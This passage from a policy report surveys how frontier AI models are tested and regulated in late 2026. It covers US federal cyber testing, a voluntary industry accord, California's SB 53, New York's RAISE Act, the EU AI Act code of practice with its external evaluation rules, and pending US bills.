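The main federal testing scheme concerns hacking. Under the executive order of June 2026, agencies use classified tests to assess models' cyber abilities. Participating developers are asked to give the government up to 30 days' access to their strongest models before any release to trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so an error might go unnoticed.

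The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports. The order creates no equivalent scheme for biology. The government may still test models' biological abilities privately, but the public cannot compare the conclusions of private tests with the developers' own.

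### What the law requires

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord calls for internal controls on risks including biosecurity, and for an independent outsider to check that these controls work. It creates no legal requirement. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may do the checking or what independence means. Desai runs a company that sells such checks, but the objection is sound, because a developer could honour the accord with either a thorough test of its safeguards or a narrow review of its paperwork.

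Existing laws go further, but they mostly require developers to explain and follow their own procedures, and they do not define how much biological risk is acceptable.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Main duty | Who decides how much risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act in force, code voluntary | Assess and reduce serious risks | Mostly the developer, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office |
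| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | The developer |
| US MONITOR Act | Proposal | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model | The government |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with biological weapons. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though they do not have to use any. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework.

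Holding developers legally to their own commitments could discourage ambitious ones. Suppose one developer commits to outside testing with safeguards off before every release and skips it once, while another never makes that commitment. Only the first has broken the law, even if the second has never let an outsider test its models. Publishing the frameworks is still useful because customers, journalists and legislators can compare them and ask why one is weaker.

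OpenAI's framework shows how much SB 53 leaves to the developer. To comply with the law, the framework defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. But the capabilities that trigger stronger safeguards did not change correspondingly. The upper two of the new framework's three capability tiers for biology closely match the older High and Critical thresholds.

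New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The version that the legislature first passed would also have required developers to meet a standard, although a vague one, by prohibiting the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed this prohibition.

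The EU comes closer to such a duty. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, and the AI Office has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Developers can sign a code of practice to help show compliance. Signatories must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among other risks. They must also define in advance how much risk they will accept, and must not release a model whose risks exceed that limit. The developer still chooses the limit, but the AI Office can challenge it.

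The code also generally requires independent external evaluations. It makes exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, and for a developer that searches in time but finds no qualified evaluator. The second exception depends on what "qualified" means, which the AI Office was still working out in 2026. In June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked experts which qualifications and degree of independence to require. The Commission has since published a report on the resulting workshop.

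US federal proposals would give the government more power, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article on the news site Transformer, describes three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One is Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Another, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Such a regulator would face the same unclear evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI face now.

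The third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which could give the evaluators much more than three weeks with a model. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release about seven more flagship models in that time.
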